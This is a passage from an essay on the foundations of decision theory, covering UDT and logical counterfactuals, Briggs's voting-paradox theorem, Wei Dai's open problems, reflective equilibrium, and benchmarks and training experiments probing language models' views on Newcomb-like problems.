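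UDT tells an agent to choose the best policy, but whether that means taking one box depends on how the agent compares policies. To compare them, it has to know what the predictor would have forecast if the agent's own algorithm had produced a different output. The algorithm is a fixed program, so its output is a mathematical fact, like the value of 7 × 8. The agent therefore has to reason about what would be true if a mathematical fact were false, which is called a logical counterfactual.

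Nobody has a satisfactory general definition of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a logical or mathematical truth were false. If 7 × 8 were 54, 7 × 9 might be 61, because it is always 7 more than 7 × 8, or it might still be 63, because the supposition changed only one line of the table. Ordinary logic can't settle which, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Similarly, the agent in Newcomb's problem could suppose that the forecast changes along with its output, which favours taking one box, or that the forecast stays as calculated, which favours taking both.

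### Problems that may have no rational answer

F1 is false if some well-posed problems have no rational answer. Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, which is mainly about conflicts between principles for forming beliefs, credits the logician Graham Priest with drawing a dilemma from Newcomb's problem in 2002. On a view like Priest's, the arguments for taking one box and for taking two can both be correct. Rationality then requires a person to take only one box and also to take both, so they will fail to meet a requirement whichever they choose.

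If that is right, a theory that yields no consistent advice about Newcomb's problem may be correct about that problem. But disagreement between two groups of intelligent people who can't persuade each other isn't strong evidence that a problem is a genuine dilemma, because one group may just be wrong. If people could call a problem a genuine dilemma whenever their theory failed on it, they could excuse almost any failure.

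Problems without a best option are more convincing. Suppose a genie offers someone any finite number of happy years. Whatever number they name, a larger one would have been better, so a rule requiring them to choose the best option rules out every choice. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* sensibly concludes that a perfectly rational choice exists when there are finitely many options with finite utilities, but that in other cases people have to prove one exists before relying on it.

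The philosopher Michael Slote came to think that such cases can be real rational dilemmas, but some of his earlier work suggests a way out. *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (Slote 1985) defends people who knowingly settle for less than the best, such as someone who isn't hungry and turns down a free snack they would enjoy, or a fairy-tale hero who wishes only for enough money to live comfortably. Economists such as Herbert Simon had described people and firms that stop looking once they find something good enough, though Simon thought a firm would still take the best option it knew about. Slote goes further and argues that people can turn down a better option that is available to them without being irrational.

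Philip Pettit objected that someone who wishes for less may fear that great wealth would corrupt them, and so still be choosing what they think is best. Slote agrees that this happens but sees no reason to think it always does. If he is right, a moderate person can answer the genie by naming a number of years that seems like plenty. A programmer could give a machine the same moderation, but would have to decide how many years count as enough.

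Even a choice between two options may have no answer. *What Will Be Best for Me?* (Baumann, 2018) considers big decisions that change what a person will later want and how they will judge their life. For example, someone who joins a monastery may come to value silence, but would have valued family life if they had become a parent. Each future self might judge its own life the better one. Baumann argues that such options may not be comparable, so there may be no rational choice.

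These examples weaken F1 as a claim about the criterion of rational choice. A complete account of rationality could include the fact that no answer to the genie is rational, or that the monastery and the family can't be compared. The examples are less helpful to someone who has to build a machine. The machine will respond to the genie's offer in some way, even if only by staying still, so its builder has to choose a response whether or not a rational one exists.

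### Briggs's theorem

A mathematical result also casts doubt on F1. EDT, CDT and Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory each give verdicts that seem wrong in some cases. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, argues that this is no accident. When a choice provides evidence about the world, a person's possible future selves will have different beliefs depending on which option they chose. Briggs treats these selves as voters and a decision theory as a voting rule.

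Two requirements then seem reasonable. The first is, roughly, that a theory should rank one option above another if all the future selves prefer it. The second is that a theory's comparison of two options should depend only on the preferences of the selves who would have chosen one of them. Briggs proves that no theory can always satisfy both.

A problem with three options shows how they conflict. A very reliable predictor has forecast which option the agent will choose, and the payoffs are as follows.

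| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Choose C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who has chosen A will believe that the predictor forecast A, and will therefore rank the options C, A, B from best to worst. Someone who has chosen B will rank them A, B, C, and someone who has chosen C will rank them B, C, A. Someone who has chosen A and someone who has chosen B would both prefer A to B. If only their opinions count in that comparison, the theory must rank A above B. For the same reason, it must rank B above C and C above A. These rankings form a cycle, so the theory has no best option.

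Adding information about how strongly each self prefers an option doesn't help, because any theory that meets the two requirements produces the same circle. A theory can still give an answer by violating one of the requirements. EDT, for instance, assigns all three options a value of about 1 and permits any of them.

Some readers objected that if people should choose for whoever they will become, somebody could justify taking a drug that would make them want nothing else. But in the cases that concern Briggs, the choice changes only what the person believes, so this objection does not apply to the theorem. A better reply is to reject one of the theorem's requirements. A supporter of EDT could say that what matters is how well each self expects to do, not whether it would rather have done something else.

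The theorem shows that every algorithm must sometimes give a verdict that violates a principle many people find attractive, not that every algorithm must leave a problem unsettled. If such a verdict counts as an unsolved dilemma, no algorithm can be free of dilemmas, and a theorist who follows Yudkowsky's advice to step back and compact further might never finish. At some point the theorist has to decide which principle to give up. Briggs thinks these violations are uncommon, because in most decisions the future selves agree and so do all plausible theories.

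### Missing foundations and missing inputs

A defender of an algorithm can also reject F2 by arguing that the algorithm is missing an input. Expected utility theory can't determine whether the farmer should harvest until somebody supplies the value of a ruined crop, but nobody thinks this makes the theory incomplete.

The best support for this reply comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once for heads and twice for tails, and erase her memory of any earlier waking. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether, on waking, she should give tails a probability of one half or two thirds. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks instead what she should do, and finds that the answer depends on her attitude to the other versions of herself.

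For example, suppose that each time she wakes she can buy a ticket for x dollars that pays 1 dollar if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings over all the wakings, a policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below 67 cents. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, the policy is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she should buy only below 50 cents. Once she has said what she values, the problem no longer looks like a gap in decision theory.

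The reply is less successful in the other cases.

| Case | What is missing | Could an input supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | A stable probability for where Death is | Not for CDT, since the choice itself changes the probability |
| Splitting six dollars | A standard of fairness | Partly, but the players may supply different standards |
| Mugging with a logical coin | How much mathematics to ignore at the start | Perhaps, as part of the prior |
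| Agent Simulates Predictor | A definition of logical counterfactuals | Probably not |

It seems fair to call something an input if two sensible agents could differ about it without either being mistaken. Beauty's concern for her other selves may qualify, but a definition of logical counterfactuals doesn't seem to, because what the predictor would have forecast shouldn't depend on what the agent likes. Someone still has to find the right definition or show that none exists.

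The reply also defends only the decision theory. A program that needs a setting for how much mathematics to ignore can't start until somebody supplies it. Calling that setting an input explains who has to provide it, but Dai asked how people could choose such things without relying on their own judgement.

### When nobody can find a dilemma

Yudkowsky's test would reveal no gap in an algorithm that settled every problem anyone could think of and whose supporters were happy with all the answers. But Dai had asked how anyone could know that no dilemmas were left. His example, the Solomonoff prior, produces no visible dilemma, because an agent that gives uncomputable universes zero probability can still decide every bet on them.

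Freaky Fairness illustrates how long such a discovery can take. It was a precise claim with a short proof, and its readers in July 2009 included Dai and Yudkowsky. The counterexample needs only three players and a prize, but nobody published it until 2011. The person who found it was so surprised earlier readers had missed it that he thought he might be wrong. Slepnev already knew about games of this kind but hadn't made the connection.

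A proof can sometimes replace the search for dilemmas. A program that maximises expected utility provably has at least one permissible answer whenever it has finitely many options with finite utilities. Proving that its answers are also acceptable would require a formal definition of "acceptable". A complete definition would already do much of what the algorithm was meant to do, and an incomplete one would leave the same worry about what had been overlooked.

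This may sound like Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In its modern form, any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list has a sentence in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute. Adding that sentence as an axiom gives a stronger theory, which has another such sentence.

One can build a similar trap for any decision algorithm that always gives an answer and never randomises. A machine works out which of two buttons the algorithm will press in this very problem, and puts money behind the other one. The algorithm gets nothing, though a different algorithm could have got the money. If its programmers change it to press the other button, somebody can build a new machine to trap the new version. The construction relies on self-reference, as Gödel's incompleteness proof does.

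But the algorithm in the trap does make a decision. It presses a button and loses. A decision algorithm can easily answer every question, for example by picking options in alphabetical order, and no theorem like Gödel's shows that a good one must leave some questions unanswered. The difficulty is in giving good answers, so Briggs's theorem, which has its roots in voting theory, is a closer comparison than Gödel's.

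The analogy with Gödel's theorem also fails because a question of arithmetic that a theory leaves unsettled usually has an answer. If the original theory is consistent, the sentence Gödel constructed is true, and a stronger theory can prove it. There may be no corresponding fact about which measure of bargaining power is fair. Gaifman notes that his puzzle differs in the opposite way from the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false", because the Liar has no truth value, while Mr Z's promise has a clear result once Adam has chosen.

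If the comparison with Gödel did hold, it would count against F3 more than for it. Mathematicians learned from his theorem that every usable set of axioms leaves something out. They didn't conclude that the axioms of arithmetic were faulty or that there were better, more fundamental ones to find.

### Dai's list of open problems

In 2023 Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a list of seven problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly gave up decision theory to study philosophical method.

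- Human values often refer to "me" or "now". A selfish person who is about to be copied may want the copies to share, but afterwards each copy wants everything for itself. UDT avoids this conflict only by assuming that agents don't have such values.
- Agents can gain by committing themselves before their rivals do, so they may race to commit before they have thought properly. It isn't clear how to make logical updatelessness work in these conditions.
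- UDT turns disagreements like the one about Sleeping Beauty into differences of preference. Dai isn't sure that this is right or where the preferences should come from.
- A few CDT agents among many UDT agents can do better than the majority.
- Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that agents can read their own source code. Humans can't, so it is unclear how they should reason about whether their choices are linked to other people's.
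- Nobody has settled how to define logical counterfactuals, or whether agents should use some other kind of conditional.

The payoffs in Tennenholtz's Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate the fourth problem. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose 90 per cent of a population follows UDT and the rest follows CDT, and nobody can tell which theory an opponent follows. If the UDT agents all cooperate, they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 they would get if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the proportions are reversed, the UDT agents do best by defecting too, and everybody gets 1.

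A CDT agent in the first population therefore doesn't want to become a UDT agent. Dai considers this a serious loss, because one of the main arguments for UDT was that other agents would want to adopt it. Some readers replied that belonging to a minority that others can't distinguish from themselves is always an advantage, and that this has little to do with decision theory. Dai answered that nobody in the example is deceived, since everyone knows the proportions.

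UDT's foundations are incomplete by Yudkowsky's test. Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track and that, as far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven problems. He added in the discussion that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

Researchers have made some progress since. In 2025, for example, Demski and his colleagues published theorems about self-trust. But they had only conjectures about logical updatelessness, so the second problem remains open. They also assume some way of evaluating policies, which is the subject of the seventh problem.

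Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, is more optimistic. She replied to Dai that her approach had already made progress on several of the problems and supported the intuition behind UDT. In her account of the fourth problem, agents start by demanding the best outcome they can hope for and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee what its members demand. Which agents cooperate depends partly on their priors. She withdrew some of her claims about this process during the discussion, and Dai continued to call most of the problems wide open.

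Kosoy and Dai also disagreed about what would count as a solution. Kosoy thinks the choice of prior is clearly subjective, because every prior does well in some universes and badly in others. Dai said he would find a solution unsatisfying if it left the prior arbitrary.

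## What human judgement contributes and whether it can be formalised

Dai was using the kind of judgement he had asked about in 2009 when he told Kosoy that he would find an arbitrary prior unsatisfying. Nobody has written a rule that separates satisfying theories from unsatisfying ones, but decision theories still gain and lose supporters because of such judgements.

### Verdicts, principles and the sense of a mistake

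Some of these judgements are about particular cases, for example that someone who may have the smoking lesion might as well smoke. Others are about principles, such as that people should prefer an act that is certain to cause better results. The two can conflict. Leonard Savage violated his own axioms when Allais showed him two pairs of lotteries. Like many people, he chose the safe option in one pair and the risky option in the other.

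Savage then pictured each lottery as 100 numbered tickets and saw that the two pairs differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay, and that within each pair those 89 pay the same whichever option one takes. He decided that his preference in the second pair had been a mistake and reversed it, though he still felt drawn to his original choice. Allais thought the usual choices were reasonable and concluded that the axiom was wrong.

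People can also sense that an argument has gone wrong before they can find the mistake. Lewis did this when he refused to accept that seeing one white ball should make anyone certain that the next would be white. His test of inductive methods did contain a mistake, but Spielman later found it somewhere Lewis hadn't suspected. Dai meant this sort of ability when he said that people can somehow tell when a prior is bad.

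### Making verdicts and principles fit

Philosophers often combine these judgements by a method that Nelson Goodman described in 1955 and John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the verdicts and principles they find most credible and looks for conflicts. When a principle conflicts with a verdict, they change the principle or drop the verdict, depending on which they are less willing to give up. They continue until no conflicts remain, and start again if a new case creates one.

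Suppose someone thinks that people should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and that nobody should choose an act merely because it would be good news. They also think people should cooperate in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the arrested clones problem with the added assumption that both clones are certain to choose alike. The last two judgements conflict, because one clone's silence can't cause the other's and is only good news about it. There are at least three ways to make the judgements consistent.

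| Theory | With the twin | Smoking lesion | What the person has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Confess | Smoke | Twins who both choose rationally serve five years each instead of one |
| EDT | Stay silent | Don't smoke (disputed) | Good news can be a reason to act |
| FDT | Stay silent | Smoke | A decision is the output of an algorithm and settles what every copy of it does |

Each position is consistent, so the method doesn't select among them. Someone who is surest of the principle will probably end up with CDT, while someone who is surest of both verdicts will tend to favour functional decision theory (FDT). The result depends on how credible each judgement seemed at the start, much as the farmers' decisions depended on their starting credences.

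### Whether a verdict can justify anything

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the critics of the slogan that rational agents should win, thinks reflective equilibrium gives verdicts a job they can't do. He set out his argument in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, which he posted on 17 March 2026. He calls a strong feeling about what to choose a verdict-level intuition, and contrasts it with a reason, a consideration that makes an option worth choosing. In outline, he argues:

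- V1. The verdict that someone should choose A is a claim that they have decisive reasons to choose A.
- V2. If anything justifies the verdict, therefore, those reasons do.
- V3. So a feeling in favour of the verdict adds no justification of its own.

He imagines a friend who played an unfamiliar dice game at a casino because it seemed obvious that they should. The rules were too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, so they chose probabilities that made playing look profitable, which is backwards. If the friend had said that the game costs 1 dollar and pays 3 dollars when a fair die comes up even, they would have given a reason to play, since the expected gain is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars.

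DiGiovanni thinks people make the same mistake in harder cases. In one, a stranger who can prove he is telling the truth asks for 5,000 dollars that would otherwise go to a malaria charity, where it might save a life. In return he will roll a trillion-sided die and turn the universe into a utopia if it shows a seven. Most people want to refuse, and some justify this by putting an upper limit on utility. If no outcome is worth more than a billion lives, for instance, the stranger's offer is worth at most a thousandth of a life. DiGiovanni replies that a utility function is supposed to represent how much people value things, so they should set a limit because of what they think about lives and utopias, and wanting to refuse the stranger isn't evidence about that.

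He applies the same method to the smoking lesion and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. He feels strongly that one should smoke, seemingly because decisions aren't about managing the news. He also feels strongly that one should cooperate with a twin, because the twin is logically guaranteed to do the same. But that also sounds like managing the news, so he asks whether the guarantee could matter in some other way. If it can't, and the independent arguments for EDT are good enough, he is prepared to accept that managing the news is fine after all.

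FDT offers another way out by treating a decision-maker as all the copies of their algorithm. DiGiovanni objects that he seems to be a human being. There may be good arguments that he is an algorithm, but he suspects that many supporters of FDT believe they are algorithms because this gives them the verdict they want about the twin.

He doesn't want people to ignore their verdicts. Verdicts led him to both of the reasons he was comparing. He accepts reflective equilibrium as a way of discovering reasons but rejects the more common version, in which verdicts and principles directly justify each other.

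The best reply is that a verdict may reflect good reasons that nobody has managed to state. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning may still be right to rely on her opinion that they need an operation, even though that opinion is only a claim that medical reasons exist. DiGiovanni allows that verdicts could work like this, but asks for their track record. Surgeons find out what happens to their patients, and people get similar feedback about easily stated reasons because they usually find one soon after noticing the verdict. They have much less experience of reasons that take years to find, and DiGiovanni says he can't think of many examples. After a long search, those are the only reasons left for a verdict to predict.

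Lewis's rejection of certainty about the white ball may be a successful intuitive verdict, since it made him doubt an argument whose fault took another year to find. But one success doesn't show that such verdicts are reliable, and people probably forget the strong ones that led to no discovery. DiGiovanni says that well-designed studies of such verdicts would affect his view. Without them, he seems right that a verdict deserves little weight once a long search has found nothing to support it.

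DiGiovanni is less convincing about the reasons themselves. He thinks some of them need no further support, such as the intuition that it would be arbitrary to give the sides of a symmetrical die different probabilities. In his view, asking whether this intuition is reliable is a category mistake, because the intuition doesn't predict anything. One reader of his post commented that the common version of reflective equilibrium seems to imply that there is no single correct decision theory, because people's intuitions differ. The same worry applies to DiGiovanni's own method, because people disagree about principles as well as about verdicts.

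His examples of good practice illustrate this. Joe Carlsmith argues that if physics fully determines both past and future, seeing ourselves as making a difference to the past is no stranger than seeing ourselves as making a difference to the future. That makes managing the news look more reasonable. Wolfgang Spohn argues that people who deliberate in front of Newcomb's boxes are discovering a commitment they already had. Because that commitment influenced the prediction, he argues, even CDT recommends taking one box. Neither argument appeals to a verdict, but they support different theories.

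DiGiovanni also doubts arguments against someone's choices that rest on a bad pattern across several situations, because they don't show what is wrong with any one preference. He thinks this objection arguably undermines most sure-loss arguments. It would also weaken Pettigrew's case against risk-weighted utility, which relies on a conflict between what an investor tells the stockbroker and what they would choose in person. Using DiGiovanni's method therefore means discarding some formal tests along with the verdicts, and relying more on one's sense of which reasons are compelling.

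### Writing the judgement down as axioms

A program might still be able to make these judgements. Formalising them could mean stating them as axioms, defining them as whatever a specified process would produce, or training a program on examples.

Axioms are the traditional way to formalise judgements about decisions. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues that decision theorists often assert verdicts without formal motivation and treat causal diagrams as rough aids to thought. It proposes rebuilding decision theory on structural equation models, which statisticians use to study cause and effect. In such a model, an equation gives each variable's value in terms of its direct causes and random influences.

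Newcomb's problem shows what this achieves. Let D be the agent's way of deciding, and let e₁ and e₂ stand for random influences. F is 1 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 otherwise. One possible model is

F = f(D, e₁), A = g(D, e₂), winnings = 1,000,000F + 1,000A.

Replacing one of the model's equations with a fixed value and recalculating gives the effect of a decision. Replacing the equation for A doesn't change F, so taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more. Replacing the equation for D changes F, so being a one-boxer pays far more. Both calculations are exact, and anyone can check them. The model doesn't determine which calculation describes making a decision, and CDT's supporters and critics disagree about this.

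Axioms in general have the same limitation. A machine can work out their consequences, but people must first decide which axioms to accept and how to describe the problem, including what the variables stand for. People must also decide what to do if a consequence looks wrong, as Savage and Allais had to.

### Pointing to a process

One can describe a process that would produce the judgement instead of stating the judgement itself. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as their wishes then agreed. The AI would work out what that is, so the programmers wouldn't have to know it.

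Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a more mathematical version in 2012, in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity*. In outline, it works like this:

1. Researchers record a great deal of data about one person's brain or behaviour.
2. They define a mathematical model of the person by considering the programs that could have produced the data and giving more weight to shorter ones.
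3. They define what this simulated person would write down after thinking for as long as they liked, in a safe virtual environment with practically unlimited computing power.
4. They tell the AI to maximise whatever utility function the simulated person would have written down.

The utility function has a definite value even if nobody runs the simulation, just as a digit of π does before anyone computes it. The AI acts on its best estimate of that value. The same method could define a decision theory or a prior.

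This gives a formal definition of a judgement that nobody has made yet. But someone has to choose the person, the virtual environment and the rule for when to stop. Step 2 also needs a prior over programs, and the earlier discussion of reference machines applies to that choice. For coherent extrapolated volition, the programmers must decide whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them and how much agreement is enough.

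The order in which the simulated person considers problems could also matter. They may settle on CDT if they spend their first century on the smoking lesion, but on FDT if they spend it on the twin case. Choosing a process may be easier than choosing a theory, because people often know whom to trust on a question they can't answer themselves. However, they base that trust on how the expert, or others like them, performed in the past, and nobody has observed a person who has thought alone for a million years.

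### Chess without grandmasters

In the 2009 exchange, Yudkowsky himself drew a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers got it to search for good moves instead of trying to reproduce centuries of human skill.

Another participant replied that Deep Blue contained a lot of advice from grandmasters. Human experts supplied its library of openings, which the participant said computers couldn't regenerate at the time. They also designed most of its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position when the search has to stop. Somebody else pointed out that Go programs had recently improved by ignoring human expertise and playing out large numbers of random games. A strong Go player doubted that this approach would ever beat the best humans.

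Later programs proved the Go player too pessimistic. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by combining a search of that kind with neural networks that had learned partly from human games. The following year, AlphaZero learned without human games. It started with only the rules and random play, then played millions of games against itself. After each game, it adjusted its scores for the positions in that game towards the final result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program whose evaluation function people had refined for years.

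This supports much of what Yudkowsky said. A search from a compact starting point regenerated the expertise that Deep Blue's designers had put in by hand, and then improved on it. But AlphaZero could correct its scores only because the rules of chess define checkmate. If it overrated a position, it lost games from there despite the high score. MuZero, a 2019 successor that learned for itself how the pieces move, still received the results of its games.

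A program that searched for decision algorithms would need a clear test of success, like checkmate in chess. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which of them has won, so a program that practised on it would get better at whatever its programmers had chosen to score. The comparison with chess works well for parts of the problem that have an agreed test, such as whether a proof is valid or a forecast was accurate, but badly for Dai's original examples, such as whether one concept of fairness is better than another.

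### Learning the judgement from examples

A program can learn to imitate people's judgements even if nobody has defined what makes them correct. Large language models learn from human writing, and this training leads them to favour particular answers to Newcomb's problem. In an informal test from June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, every model chose one box. In early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found that the models it tested chose both to take one box and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, as FDT recommends. It calls itself an exploration and says the questions would ideally have been repeated thousands of times.

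In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a more systematic test, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test understanding, such as what CDT would recommend, and have right answers. Others ask for the model's own view. Models that scored higher on understanding also tended to favour EDT over CDT. The current version, DTBench, has 407 questions about understanding and 130 about the model's view, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Random guessing scores 40 per cent on the understanding questions.

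*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives a sample question about whether someone about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem should buy and wear a sleep mask. This resembles the case of the EDT agent that pays not to see inside the box. The paper measures how similar two models are by how often their answers to such questions match, and studies whether models cooperate more when they learn that they are alike. Two models that answered at random would match about 34 per cent of the time.

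Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported the same correlation between understanding and agreement with EDT in the company's recent models. Both also rose when a model used more computation on its answer. The company looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT gave the same answer as EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT instead, and it chose that answer in 10. So its apparent preference for EDT may largely be a preference for FDT. However, no expert had recorded what FDT recommends in these cases, so the count relies on Mythos 5's own reading of the theory.

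The dataset was not meant to separate EDT from FDT. In the discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, members of the team that made it explained that the two theories agree on nearly all the questions. They included very few cases like the smoking lesion, because many supporters of EDT deny that EDT forbids smoking. Some questions also measure more than one thing. In one, a programming assistant notices that a program will learn to act more like CDT than EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone could give it for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

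Models may have picked up their preference against CDT from people who write about decision theory online. A model that learns more from those people could gain both their understanding and their opinions, so the correlation may not be evidence that anyone who understands the subject well will reject CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows how easily training can change a model's opinions about decision theory.

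The researchers had copies of Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 play the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how it would do against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

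Suppose half of the 16 copies cooperate. A cooperator faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so it averages (7 − 8)/15, about −0.07 points. A defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so it averages 16/15, about 1.07 points. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though each copy would get 1 point if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The scoring method builds in CDT's approach because it changes one answer while holding the others fixed, as CDT does.

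After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and only 2 moved the other way. Before training, none of Kimi's answers called cooperating with a twin irrational, but afterwards 18 of 20 did. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, however, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after. The researchers chose an artificial set-up to make the effect easy to find, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Still, this is a clear example of training on a score changing a model's philosophical opinion, even though the score didn't directly target that opinion.

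Models could also learn to judge arguments, which is closer to what DiGiovanni recommends. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three tests in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The first, with 60 per cent of the weight, compares a model's ratings of philosophical arguments with those of human experts. It contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, and Cooper rated nearly all the arguments. The second, with 20 per cent, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. The third, also with 20 per cent, is the part of DTBench that has right answers.

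By August 2026, Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the DTBench questions correctly, so models had almost mastered the theories. The best models were still well below the estimated limits on the other two tests. Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even a model with the best possible judgement to score only about 85 out of 100 on the arguments. The limit for the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100), and the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

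A model that reached the limit would have learned to rate arguments much as Cooper does. This could be very useful, but it would show that her judgement can be learned, not that it is correct. To help check whether it is correct, groups of four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments and then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total. Their agreement is good evidence that the ratings aren't just personal taste, though people with similar training can share a mistake.

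People disagree about Newcomb's problem, so it matters a great deal whose judgements a model learns. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 47 per cent of 100 philosophers of language favoured two boxes and 25 per cent favoured one. Among LessWrong users in 2013, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. A model trained to match one group would get the problem wrong by the other's standards.

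Language models also don't preserve the range of human opinion. Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take?* reports that David Freeborn gave several models the same survey of philosophers and found that they often agree with one another where philosophers don't. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* reports a variance of 0.071 for philosophers' answers and between 0.020 and 0.040 for language models' answers. Agreement among ten models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their views separately.

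A trained network satisfies the definition of a formal rule, since a machine can apply it exactly. But nobody wrote the rule, and people can't simply read it to see which reasons it uses. They have to check it by comparing its answers with judgements they already trust, so they still need some judgements to start from.

### Philosophy as something to understand

Dai would prefer people to understand what they are doing when they philosophise. Metaphilosophy is his name for the study of how people solve philosophical problems and how they can tell that they have solved them. His 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests that philosophy might be a slow but very general way of solving problems, which people use when they have no faster method. If so, a program might be able to do it. But the description doesn't explain what would show that a slow search is getting closer to the truth.

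He thinks the history of the subject shows why this is necessary. Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction both once looked very good, but turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. If a team of AI builders develops another such idea, he doesn't see how they could become confident that it needs no further correction.

Few people have joined him. One reader of his post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called the concept "hopelessly broad", because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will arrive at it. This is a fair complaint about the name, but some of the questions under it are specific. For example, one could ask why Spielman could point to a fault in Lewis's reasoning and Lewis could check it, while in the dispute over Newcomb's problem each side has understood the other's arguments for decades without conceding.

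Yudkowsky would answer that some such disputes persist because people are confused, and that a formal theory need not reproduce their confusion. Armstrong's treatment of Sleeping Beauty supports him, since there may be nothing left to argue about once Beauty has said what she values. Logical counterfactuals are harder to dismiss as confusion, because UDT can't compare policies without them.

Dai himself isn't sure that the question about Beauty has gone away. So people can disagree about whether an analysis has cleared up a confusion or just changed the subject, and nobody has a formal test for that either. Builders who programmed in only the compact part of philosophy and treated the rest as confusion would be relying on their own judgement to separate the two.

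Forethought's interview with Dai covers the worry that AI systems' philosophical ability may lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science, where training can use clearer feedback. It also covers a related worry about what he calls illegible problems, crucial issues that hardly anyone has noticed. The assumption that the universe is computable was arguably one of these.

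There may also be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences, and people may only elaborate on habits their upbringing and history gave them. In that case, metaphilosophy would have nothing to discover. One person discussing this with Dai concluded that if there is no right method for an AI to find, people can't leave the search to the AI and should work out which ways of thinking they endorse before they hand over any decisions.
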